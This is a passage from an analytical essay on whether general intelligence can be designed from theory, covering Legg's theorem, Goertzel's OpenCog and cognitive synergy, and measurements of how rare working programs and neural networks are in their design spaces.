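Muehlhauser still thought the ideal was the right starting point. In his dialogue with Goertzel, he said that to give an AI an accurate model of reality, he would use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory, a theory of how to choose under uncertainty. Goertzel objected that the usual justifications of probability theory assume unlimited computing power. One of them, for example, requires every line of reasoning to a conclusion to give it the same probability, which no limited mind can guarantee. He added that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very scarce. Muehlhauser is right that finite machines can approximate an ideal, but AIXI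 has endless bad approximations as well as good ones, and the mathematics gives no way to tell them apart in advance.

### Legg's theorem

One might hope for a short program that comes close to Solomonoff's method and runs on a real computer. In 2006 Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program as general as that cannot be short. His predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next symbol. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. The proof is brief:

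1. Take any predictor *p*. Run it, and at each step write down the opposite of its guess. The result is a sequence that *p* gets wrong every time.
2. A program that writes this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and an instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a small constant.
3. Suppose *p* can learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less. It can't learn this one, so this one must have a complexity above *n*.
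4. Therefore K(*p*) is greater than *n* − *c*.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity must contain about a million bits. Legg also proved that, beyond some value of *n*, mathematicians cannot prove that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of up to *n* bits of complexity. If they could, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor proved to be this powerful. The program would then be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the first result. He put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

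The theorem may be a less serious problem than it looks for anyone who wants to derive a design from theory before building it, because it covers every sequence up to a given complexity, including some that no computer could produce in practice. Legg showed that a single simple predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, though the predictor would need an impractical amount of computing time. Human-level intelligence probably doesn't require predicting the remaining sequences, since people can't predict them either.

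The complexity can also come from data instead of the builder. K(*p*) measures the complexity of the finished predictor, and a short learning program that has absorbed a large amount of data can become a very complex predictor even though nobody wrote most of it. So the theorem is compatible with a simple theory of learning if experience supplies the rest of the complexity, which is roughly what Goertzel was betting on.

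### From all possible worlds to this one

Legg thought the only reasonable way forward was to restrict the problem. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) restricts it in three steps, which he presents as a route from intelligence in general to a design that people can build.

Goertzel first drops the requirement that an agent do well in every computable world. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher on their measure than some existing learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Goertzel and Monroe remark that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen. Goertzel argues that specialised learning methods waste time in so many computable environments that, averaged over all goals and environments, they offer little over brute-force search, but that they may be very useful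 for the goals people have in this universe.

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) turns this into a measure called pragmatic general intelligence. In simplified form, it is

Σ ν(μ) × γ(*g*, μ) × V(π, *g*, μ), summed over goals *g* and environments μ.

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of a goal within it, and V is how well the agent achieves that goal. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses.

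The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose Hold and Switch each get a weight of 0.05 and chess gets 0.9. The two-step learner now scores 0.09, and the chess machine, which came last before, scores 0.9 and is rated ten times as intelligent. Someone who sets the weights too narrowly can therefore call a chess computer generally intelligent. The weights need to cover at least the variety of problems people deal with.

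This step makes the target region larger, because a system no longer has to cope with worlds nobody will ever encounter. It doesn't rule out any designs, but the next two steps narrow the choice.

### The Embodied Communication Prior

Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposed a way to set the weights. He judges how simple something is by how easily agents with bodies could communicate it to one another, rather than by the length of a program. He calls this the Embodied Communication Prior, where a prior is a set of weights assigned before seeing any evidence.

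Agents who share a world and have similar bodies can communicate in several ways. You can tell someone that the shop is closed, show them how to tie a knot, point at a snake, act out what happened yesterday, or make it clear what you want. Goertzel matches these ways of communicating to kinds of knowledge: declarative (facts), procedural (skills), attentional (what to notice), sensory and episodic (perceptions and events), and intentional (goals). He expects a mind with limited resources to reflect the structure of the world it deals with, so it should have a distinct type of memory and a suitable learning method for each kind of knowledge. This would rule out designs that force all knowledge into one format.

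The argument is weakest where it moves from kinds of knowledge to kinds of memory. Goertzel says in his own summary that this step needs further assumptions about the statistics of what agents communicate. Even if the world does contain five kinds of knowledge, one large learning system might learn to handle all of them without anyone building five memories into it. The prior is a reason to expect a certain organisation in a finished mind, but it doesn't show that the builder has to supply that organisation.

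### Cognitive synergy

Every learning method has problems on which the possibilities multiply faster than it can check them. A system looking for a procedure of 20 steps, with 10 options at each step, has 10²⁰ candidates to choose from, or about 66 bits of selection. If facts it has stored rule out all but two options at each step, about a million candidates remain, or 20 bits. Goertzel calls this kind of help cognitive synergy and thinks it may be a general principle of any intelligence that runs on realistic hardware.

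In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) defines cognitive synergy using a formal notion of "stuckness". Goertzel and Monroe informally describe a stuck process as one that has many choices and little reason to prefer any of them. Two processes are synergetic if each can help the other when it gets stuck. This requires each to read the other's unfinished work as well as its final answers, so the builder needs a common format for both. This excludes designs that simply connect a good vision program to a good reasoning program and let them exchange final answers.

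Goertzel's case against needing a full theory relies on learning from experiments with partial systems, but his own account of synergy makes those experiments less informative. Goertzel and Monroe cite an argument that a set of ten processes can work together very well even though no five of them do. If so, a half-built system may perform no better than a bad design, and testing it gives its builders little guidance. This is the same problem as in Yudkowsky's telephone analogy.

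### OpenCog

Goertzel has been trying to build such a system since 1997, first as Webmind, then as the Novamente Cognition Engine, and since 2008 as OpenCog, an open-source project. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime Overview*, describes the intended mind, CogPrime, which OpenCog only partly implements. These are its main components:

- The Atomspace is a shared memory. It stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links, which can stand for facts, programs, goals or events.
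- Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, draw conclusions from uncertain facts. Each statement has a probability and a number that shows how much confidence the evidence justifies.
- MOSES learns procedures by evolution. It varies small programs, tests them, and builds new ones from the best.
- ECAN distributes attention like money in an economy. Items that prove useful earn more of it, so the system spends its time on them.
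- A simulation engine replays remembered events and plays out imagined ones.
- A deep learning system, such as one called DeSTIN, handles raw sensory data.

The system chooses its actions using rules of the form "in this context, this procedure achieves this goal". For a virtual dog learning to fetch, the context is that a ball is in view and the teacher has said "fetch", the procedure is to run to the ball and bring it back, and the goal is praise. MOSES might search for the procedure, while PLN reasons from an earlier game with a stick and ECAN keeps the search away from irrelevant objects in the room.

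Goertzel uses the mathematics of the ideal learner as a rule of thumb. OpenCog's program learning is explicitly biased toward short programs, an idea he took from the theory of Solomonoff induction. This is an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The theory explains why such a bias is sensible, but Goertzel still has to decide how strong to make it and what else the system needs.

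The rest was supposed to come from experience. Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, argued that infants learn to think largely by learning to use their bodies, and that even abstract language is full of metaphors drawn from seeing and moving. *CogPrime Overview* therefore proposes to give the system a robot or virtual body and a setting like a human childhood. Teachers would demonstrate, reward, correct and explain, and the system would also explore by itself. It would start with some built-in rules of language and revise them as it learned. In January 2012 Goertzel estimated that the design was "maybe 50% implemented", and expected the finished program to begin as "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that would still need an education.

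### Results so far

By 2009, a partial version of the design was controlling virtual pets and drawing new conclusions from relationships that software had extracted from text. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, 2011) describes its use with animated characters and robots. These were useful trials of particular components, but they did not test whether a complete system could reach human-level intelligence by learning.

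Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity," and at a conference in 2009 he said that he had seven years left (The New Atlantis, 2009). His forecast depended on people really trying. The ten years ended in 2016 without a positive singularity, but that condition makes it hard to say whether the forecast was wrong.

In 2021 he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had built a human-level AGI. He said OpenCog and its predecessors had supported some practical, narrow applications, and that many of the experiments were meant more to help understand the problem than to produce impressive results. By then he was redesigning the system as OpenCog Hyperon, which works more closely with neural networks and can spread its Atomspace over many computers. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that when the original project began, researchers lacked the hardware and data for rapid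 experiments, so they made progress mostly by thinking about concepts. That is a fair explanation of the slow start, but it also means that the theory developed for years with few experiments to correct it.

According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange and a weak source for claims about AI, Hyperon was supporting pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robotics by 2025. In August 2025, *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025) still presented the system as "a practical path" to AGI. None of these accounts describes a finished system that has gone through the planned childhood. OpenCog is therefore poor evidence that the approach works, but it doesn't refute the approach either, because nobody has run the full experiment.

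### Wang, Thórisson and Loosemore

Other AGI researchers also work from partial theories, but leave out different parts. Pei Wang, Goertzel's co-author on the foundations of AGI, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang thinks minds are normally short of time and knowledge, and that a design should assume this from the start. AIXI is almost the opposite, since it has unlimited computing power.

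Wang's system, NARS, attaches two numbers to each belief. If *w* is the number of relevant observations and *w*⁺ is the number that support the belief, its frequency is *w*⁺/*w* and its confidence is *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant, often 1. If seven of ten observed swans are white, the belief "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.7 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If 700 of 1,000 are white, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.999. Confidence never reaches 1, so NARS can revise any belief it has learned. Wang's principle rules out systems that need complete information or unlimited time before they answer. He relies on one unified logic, whereas Goertzel expects a mind to need several cooperating methods. Both could be right if the target region contains designs of both kinds.

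Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University wants builders to specify even less. He argues that a mind has too many interacting parts for people to assemble by hand, so they should write a small "seed" program that constructs most of its own architecture as it learns. He and his colleagues built such a system, called AERA. After about 20 hours of watching two people conduct a simulated television interview about recycling, one version learned to play either role, including when to speak and where to point. This is evidence that a system can learn skills without its builders writing out the details, although an interview on one subject is far from general intelligence. The builders only have to find the seed, but that is still a design problem because most small programs would not grow into anything useful.

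In 2007, Richard Loosemore thought intelligence was probably a complex system, meaning that the rules its parts follow produce its overall behaviour, but nobody can work out that behaviour from the rules. Conway's Game of Life is a simple example. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Some patterns travel across the grid, but you would not guess this from reading the rules, and people found them by running the game. Loosemore recommended building many variants of a design that stays close to what psychologists know about human thinking, and observing which ones behave intelligently.

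If Loosemore is right, the theory-first programme cannot succeed, because the derivation it requires doesn't exist. But his argument also counts against Goertzel, who has to predict that certain components will produce synergy when properly connected. Goertzel and Monroe accept that properties of this kind are "very hard to deduce from properties of the parts". Still, people can sometimes predict a system's overall behaviour without following its details, as when a physicist calculates the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. We will probably have to build minds and measure them to find out whether they are more like gases or the Game of Life.

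### Which designs would fail?

The main objection to Goertzel's theory is that it is too loose to predict which designs will fail. *CogPrime Overview* lists 14 key claims and suggests that a reader who accepts them should probably accept the approach as viable. But many of the claims are only that some method is "a good way" to do something, and that a particular program is "one good realization" of it. Such a claim can be true even if most systems built on it are useless. When a system disappoints, its builders can say that it lacked a component, that its components didn't fit together well enough, or that it needed more teaching.

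The Wright brothers were in a better position because their partial theory predicted a figure for lift, so they could measure how far a glider fell short of it. Goertzel acknowledges that no theory yet guides AGI design as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft design. He describes his argument for CogPrime as qualitative, so it gives no figure for *T*, the number of bits that theory contributes to the search, or for how well a half-finished system should perform.

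The theory does, however, make a definite and risky prediction. *OpenCog Hyperon* says that human-level AGI "will defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", and includes in these any architecture centred on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. If such a system reached human level, it would show that builders do not have to design separate memories and learning methods and fit them together. Goertzel could reply that the network had developed its own synergy during training, but he would then be conceding that learning can produce the synergy he thought the architecture had to provide.

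In 2021 he acknowledged that researchers with too weak an idea of what a mind is may waste time in dead ends that a deeper understanding would have ruled out. But he also noted that solid-state physicists have created remarkable new materials without settling what matter ultimately is. As a compromise, he starts with philosophy and uses mathematics to connect it to engineering, though he admits that gaps remain between philosophy and mathematics and between mathematics and engineering.

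At the end of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), Goertzel says he has a strong intuition that OpenCog can become a human-level intelligence, but that he can fully defend by argument only the claim that this "seems plausible". He writes that for both him and Muehlhauser, "reason is far weaker than intuition". Goertzel thus concedes much of Yudkowsky's complaint that builders like him have no right to expect their AIs to work. But he also observes that people need much less confidence to try something than to stop others from trying it. A builder who has no right to expect success can still have good reason to run the experiment, especially if a failure would show what to change.

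## How small is the region, and by what measure?

Neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel put a number on *B*, the bits of selection it takes to pick out the target region. Doing so requires choosing a measure, and most design spaces offer no neutral choice. For example, the part of a disc within half a radius of the centre is a quarter of the disc's area, so picking it out takes 2 bits. But if points are picked by choosing a random direction and a random distance from the centre, half of them land in that part, so picking it out takes only 1 bit. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for neural networks. Sampling a network's parameters evenly produces a very uneven sample of the functions that the network can compute.

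### The shortest working design

For programs, we can work out the effect of the measure exactly. A self-delimiting program marks its own end, so the computer ignores whatever follows it. Suppose the five bits 10110 are a self-delimiting program that works. Of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, 32 begin with 10110, one for each way of filling the last five places, so the fraction is 1/32. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, 2⁹⁹⁵ begin with it, which is again 1/32.

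In general, if a working design has *k* bits, the fraction of *n*-bit strings that begin with it is

2^(*n* − *k*) / 2^*n* = 2^−*k*,

however large *n* is. This is also the weight that Solomonoff induction gives to a program of *k* bits. The target region therefore takes at most *k* bits of selection, where *k* is the length of the shortest working design. Other designs can only make the region larger. A second five-bit design would raise the fraction to 1/16.

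So the first premise of the small-target argument, that the space of designs is enormous, doesn't support its conclusion here. Making the strings a million times longer adds a vast number of failures, but the proportion of successes stays the same.

The length of the shortest working design gives only an upper bound on the selection needed to find the region. If that design has 1,000 bits, finding the region takes at most 1,000 bits of selection, but it could take far fewer. If 2⁹⁹⁰ designs of that length work, it takes at most 10 bits.

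Nobody knows the length of the shortest design for a general intelligence, but human DNA gives a very rough idea. Adami and LaBar (2015) estimate in *From Entropy to Information* that it carries about half a billion bits of information, on the assumption that about 8 per cent of it has a function. Much of that information has nothing to do with thinking, but DNA also needs a cell to read it and a childhood in which intelligence can develop, and a program for an ordinary computer would have to replace both. Even if half a billion bits were right, it would be an upper limit on the shortest length, and the region it implies would still be far too small to hit by chance.

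### Programs that copy themselves

The argument also assumes that the computer ignores leftover bits. If every bit of a string had to be right, a 1,000-bit design would be one string in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Real systems fall between these two extremes, and researchers have counted the successes in one of them.

Avida is a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program is a string of instructions from a set of 26. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could copy themselves. No program of seven instructions could. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) gives a complete count of 36,171 self-copying programs of nine instructions. For longer programs, Adami and LaBar tested random samples of up to a billion.

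| Instructions | Possible programs | Self-copying programs per billion | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 | 27.8 |
| 9 | 5 × 10¹² | 6.7 | 27.2 |
| 15 | 2 × 10²¹ | 58 | 24.0 |
| 30 | 3 × 10⁴² | 106 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁴¹ | 57 | 24.1 |

The space grows by 130 powers of ten from the first row to the last, but the bits of selection stay between 23 and 28. Up to 30 instructions, extra length helps because the copying code can go in more positions. Adami and LaBar suggest that longer programs do slightly worse because they are more likely to contain an instruction that breaks the copying.

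The counts also show that a single known design can be a misleading guide to how rare working designs are. Avida experiments usually start with a hand-written program, and one standard version has 15 instructions. If it were the only working program of its length, finding one would take 70.5 bits, but the measured figure is 24. Someone who judges the rarity of minds from the complexity of the human brain could overestimate it in the same way, although nobody knows by how much.

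Programs that copy themselves are rare in Avida partly because of what its 26 instructions do. Adami and LaBar point out that such programs would be very easy to find if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". About 27 per cent of eight-letter strings would then contain that letter, so the target would take less than 2 bits to specify instead of 28. Similarly, a programming language with the right basic operations can make a target much larger without changing what counts as success.

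Adami and LaBar also changed the measure while keeping the target fixed. They searched for the word "origins" among random strings of seven letters. With all 26 letters equally likely, each string has a one in 8 billion chance of matching, and they found no match in a billion tries. When they drew each letter at its frequency in English, they found two matches in a billion tries. Knowing those frequencies saved about 4 bits. A builder's partial theory can save bits in the same way.

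### The volume around a trained network

A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so nobody can count the settings that work. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimated a volume, measured by the random distribution used to set a network's parameters before training. This volume is the probability that one draw from that distribution gives a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one.

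Their method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained network and pick a random direction, meaning a particular mixture of changes to all the parameters.
2. Move in that direction until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a fixed amount. They set this at 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of directions.
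4. Calculate the volume from the distances, giving more weight to parameter settings that the starting distribution makes more likely.

Volume grows as the distance raised to the power of the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, a direction 1 per cent longer than another accounts for about 10^134,000 times as much volume. A few long directions therefore contain nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. To aim at longer directions, Scherlis and Belrose used records that the training procedure already keeps, which indicate how sensitive the error is to each parameter.

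They tried the method on a network of 4,810 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, an image classifier of 3.4 million parameters, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, the estimated chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 for every parameter.

The 1.2 billion bits is the only figure in bits discussed here for a trained language model. It is a ceiling, because the method can badly underestimate the volume but is very unlikely to overestimate it by much. It also covers only the surroundings of one network, and there may be any number of equally good networks elsewhere. Some of these are trivial copies, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. A layer of 1,024 units has 2⁸⁷⁶⁹ such rearrangements, but counting them all would take only 8,769 bits off the 1.2 billion.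 The method doesn't show how many networks do equally well in a different way, which is the important question.

The figure also depends on how similar a network must be to count. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume shrinks with a stricter limit roughly as expected for a simple bowl-shaped error. On that rule, a limit ten times stricter adds about 50 million bits. Measuring the length of a self-delimiting program instead gives a different ceiling. At 16 bits per parameter, Pythia fits in a file of about 500 million bits, so the program would need no more than that plus the code to run the model, which is less than half of 1.2 billion bits.

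Comparisons between networks are probably more reliable than the totals. The volume shrank during training, so a network that had learned more was harder to find by chance. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do badly on images outside its training set. Its volume was smaller than a normal classifier's, which suggests that networks that generalise well take up more of the space than those that have memorised their examples.

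### Why random networks are not random functions

Only a tiny fraction of all parameter settings fit the training data. Among those that do, the fraction that also do well on new data can be surprisingly large. Most of the research is about this second fraction.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd numbers from even ones, then tested it on 100 more. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images as odd or even, and a network this large could learn to produce any of them while getting all the training images right. Only about 1 in 10²⁵ of these labellings has three mistakes or fewer. If all labellings were equally likely, it would take about 83 bits of information to pick out one that accurate.

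They then compared two ways of choosing a network. The first was stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which is gradient descent on small random batches of the data. The second was to draw parameters at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they used an approximation that holds for very wide networks. With a million samples of each, SGD made 1.88 mistakes per 100 images on average and random drawing made 1.61. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the results in both cases.

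An average of 1.61 mistakes means that at least 60 per cent of the randomly drawn networks made three or fewer. Under this measure, a good labelling takes less than 1 bit instead of 83, although the target is the same. But the measure counts only networks that get 10,000 training images right, and most of the difficulty is now in meeting that condition.

The explanation seems to be that most random settings of an ordinary network compute simple functions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies functions that give a yes or no for each of 128 possible inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and most are complicated, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. But in a suitable network, each extra bit also roughly halves the chance that random parameters produce a particular function. The two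 effects cancel, so random parameters produce simple functions about as often as complicated ones, even though there are far fewer simple functions.

They also weakened this bias by starting with larger random parameters. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But after training on 64 of the inputs, these networks did much worse on the other 64 than the original networks when the correct function was simple. A learner with no bias did no better than chance. When the correct function was very complicated, every network did badly. These results are good evidence that the bias helps to cause generalisation, because the experiment changed the bias directly.

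Not all neural networks have this bias. Teney and colleagues gave many kinds of networks random parameters and measured how wavy and how compressible their outputs were. With ReLU, a common unit that passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, nearly all the networks computed simple functions at any depth. With other units, such as ones based on a sine wave, the functions became much more complicated as the networks got deeper or their parameters larger. The researchers also built a network with no preference for simple functions. With random parameters, it produced something like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

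Choosing ReLU therefore means choosing a measure, and this choice is worth a lot of bits. Most people who chose ReLU weren't thinking about measures. According to Teney and colleagues, the usual explanation for ReLU's success is that it keeps training signals from fading in deep networks.

### Finding good networks by guessing

If most networks that fit the data also generalise well, it should be possible to find them without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with "guess and check", drawing random parameters until a network labelled every training example correctly. With very few training examples, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

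The follow-up studies disagreed. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the guessing on tasks with at most 32 training examples and found that SGD did better. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang's group had set the starting parameters and scaled the error. Physicists then estimated volumes with methods from molecular simulation, in experiments with much more data, and found that typical networks did about as well as SGD or better.

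Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They studied networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, using a method from physics called Wang–Landau sampling. The method takes a random walk through the parameter settings, steering away from kinds of network it has already visited often. After hundreds of millions of steps, the amount of steering applied to each kind shows how common it is. The longest runs took more than three weeks.

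With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical network that fitted all of them got 28.5 per cent of new images right, compared with 58.7 per cent for networks trained by gradient descent. Blind guessing would get 10 per cent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent, so the gap fell from about 30 points to 13.5. The gap also shrank overall in the other two architectures and on pictures of clothing, though in one case it widened again between 300 and 600 images.

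The architecture explains much of the success, and gradient descent also contributes, especially when data is scarce. Whether this holds for large models is an open question. Pakman and colleagues say they did not set out to model large-scale training, and their curves show only the relative numbers of good and bad networks, not what fraction of all networks fit the data.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have since proved something close to a neural version of the program-length argument. Suppose a small network, *w* units wide and *d* layers deep, computes the right function. A larger network of width *W* and depth *D* then has a great many settings that compute almost the same function, because the small one can sit inside it in many ways. If someone picks at random among all the settings that fit *n* training examples, the chance of a wrong answer on a new example is at most about

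*wdWD* / *n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Making the large network ten times wider gives it about a hundred times as many parameters but raises this limit only tenfold. As with programs, the size of the smallest working design matters a great deal. The proof covers real-valued parameters and many layers, and a related result allows for some wrong labels in the data. But it takes for granted that someone has already found settings that fit the examples, and Madhow and Wang note that nobody could feasibly run this kind of learner.

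### The thicket around a pretrained model

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, changes the size of the region. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and added a small random number to every parameter. They measured what share of these random changes improved the model's score on a task. The share rose steadily with model size.

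One training method tries several thousand random changes to a pretrained model, keeps the best 50 or so, and decides each answer by a vote among the resulting models. In most tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, it matched or beat the standard post-training methods. On models without pretraining, its score stayed near zero at every size tested.

Both experiments search the same parameters for the same skills, but they centre their guesses at different points, and pretraining found a very good centre for one of them. This doesn't show that competent models are common, because pretraining had already supplied the bits of selection.

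Some of the improvements were also shallow. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model got an extra 12.3 per cent of the questions right by reasoning better and another 19.0 per cent just by writing its answers in the required format. Most of the changes that helped with one task also made the model worse at others, so a high density of specialists is weak evidence of a high density of *general* ability. In November, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reported a similar search of 18 models with 300 random changes at each of several strengths. The 20 best changes for each model were then tested on new questions. In 12 of the models at least one of the 20 still helped, and on average about one in five did.

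### Architectures and the people who choose them

Random search does well at finding good architectures, though one might expect this search to be harder because no gradient shows how to change a network's design. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with specialised search programs on two standard tests, one with text and one with images. Random search that dropped poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method at the time.

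Good architectures must therefore be fairly common in the spaces that these programs search. But people designed those spaces after years of finding out what works. Suppose that 4 of 1,024 architectures are good, so finding one takes 8 bits of information. An expert narrows the list to 8 candidates and keeps all 4 good ones. A random pick from the short list now succeeds half the time, and anyone who looks only at that search will conclude that the problem takes 1 bit, even though the expert supplied another 7.

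*Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) deliberately narrows a search space. It starts with AnyNet, a space that puts few restrictions on the structure of an image network. It compares whole populations of networks instead of looking for a single best network, and each comparison suggests a further restriction. The final space, RegNet, is simpler and has a higher concentration of top performers. Its rules about which regular patterns tend to succeed are a good example of a partial theory.

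Good designs become rare again when people build less of their knowledge into the search space. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search for complete learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations. The paper uses the success rate of random search to estimate the "density of acceptable algorithms". Such algorithms were sparse even for easy problems, and random search fell further behind evolutionary search as the tasks got harder.

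The same caution applies to the variety of architectures in use. Engineers have built capable language models with transformers, state-space models (which carry forward a running summary of the text), and hybrids of the two. This is mildly encouraging, because it means the region contains more than one architecture. But engineers tried these architectures because they had reasons to expect them to work, and the published results leave out the far larger number that nobody would think to try. Teney and colleagues make a similar complaint about the idea that all neural networks generalise well, which ignores how selective researchers have been.

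### Why there is no figure for general intelligence

The measurements so far are of quite different things:

| Design space | Target | Measure | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida programs of 8 instructions | Copies itself | Equal weight | 27.8 |
| Labellings of 100 images | At most 3 mistakes | Equal weight | 83 |
| The same labellings | At most 3 mistakes | Random parameters that fit the training data | Less than 1 |
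| Parameters of Pythia 31M | Behaves almost exactly like one trained model | Random starting parameters | At most about 1.2 billion |
| Image architectures in RegNet | Top performance | Equal weight within a space people chose | Higher density than in AnyNet |

None of the targets is general intelligence, and more work alone would not be enough to add it to the table. A computer can check in a moment whether an Avida program copies itself. A test of general intelligence would need an agreed threshold, and it would have to give each candidate time to learn, since a newborn baby would fail almost any exam.

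Sampling also can't measure very small regions. If a billion random designs all fail, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in a billion would succeed. That means it takes at least 28 bits to specify the region. The true figure might be 30 bits or 30 billion, and a billion failures would be consistent with either. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this problem by starting from a network that already works, but for the same reason their method can't measure how common working networks are in general.

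The second premise of the small-target argument, that the region is an extremely small part of the space, is therefore very plausible if parameters are picked blindly, but no figure supports it for any other way of picking them. Builders start with a programming language, a type of unit and a training method, all of which change the measure. The theory-first view depends on how small the region remains after those choices, and none of these experiments measures that.

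## Does a small target make the search hopeless?

If the target region is still tiny after builders have chosen a programming language, a type of unit and a training method, the time it takes to find depends on how much the searcher learns from each miss. The biologist Richard Dawkins made this point in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, each one of 26 capital letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length. If only this one counts as a success, finding it takes log₂(27²⁸), or about 133, bits of selection.

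### One phrase, six searches

A computer that guesses whole strings at random, and is told only whether each guess is exactly right, needs about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ guesses on average. At a billion guesses a second, that would take almost 30 trillion times the age of the universe.

Now suppose the computer also learns which letters are right. It keeps those and redraws the rest, and each redrawn letter has a 1 in 27 chance of coming right. After *t* rounds, the chance that the whole phrase is right is

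(1 − (26/27)^*t*)²⁸.

The chance of having found the whole phrase is 52 per cent after 100 rounds and more than 98 per cent after 200, and the average search takes about 105. Dawkins's own program instead copied a string many times with random errors and kept the copy closest to the phrase. In the run he printed, it finished in 43 generations.

Specifying the target takes 133 bits in all these searches, but they gain that information at very different rates. A report of "not perfect" rules out only one of 10⁴⁰ strings, while a report on whether each letter is correct supplies about 6 bits in the first round.

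Feedback can also be coarser. Suppose the computer is told only when a whole block of letters is right, and then keeps that block.

| Letters in a block | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 105 |
| 2 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 1.4 million |
| 7 | 22 billion |
| 14 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 28 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |

At a billion rounds a second, the search takes 22 seconds with blocks of seven letters and about 5,000 years with blocks of fourteen. The search time depends almost entirely on the longest stretch in which the searcher gets no sign of progress. Finding all 28 letters with feedback on every four is much easier than finding 14 letters with no feedback, although the shorter phrase takes half as many bits to specify. Someone who knows only how small the target is can't tell which of these searches they face.

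In Dawkins's example, the computer can score letters only because someone has given it the answer. Dawkins himself warned that the model is misleading here, because nature has no distant target to compare animals with. AI researchers have no finished mind to compare their designs with either, but they can score performance. They can count a chess program's wins, for instance, without knowing what a perfect chess program looks like.

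Such scores help only if designs closer to a working one also tend to perform better. The search landscape is the way performance varies between neighbouring designs. Letter-by-letter feedback makes it a long slope leading up to the phrase, while all-or-nothing feedback makes it flat everywhere except at the phrase itself. A search can also climb towards the wrong target. If the computer scored resemblance to some other line of *Hamlet*, the search would be just as quick but would end at the wrong line.

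### No free lunch

There is a theorem to the effect that slopes are not the normal case. In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved a set of results now called the no-free-lunch theorems. The one for search compares methods that never test the same design twice. In symbols,

Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *a*) = Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *b*), summed over every landscape *f*.

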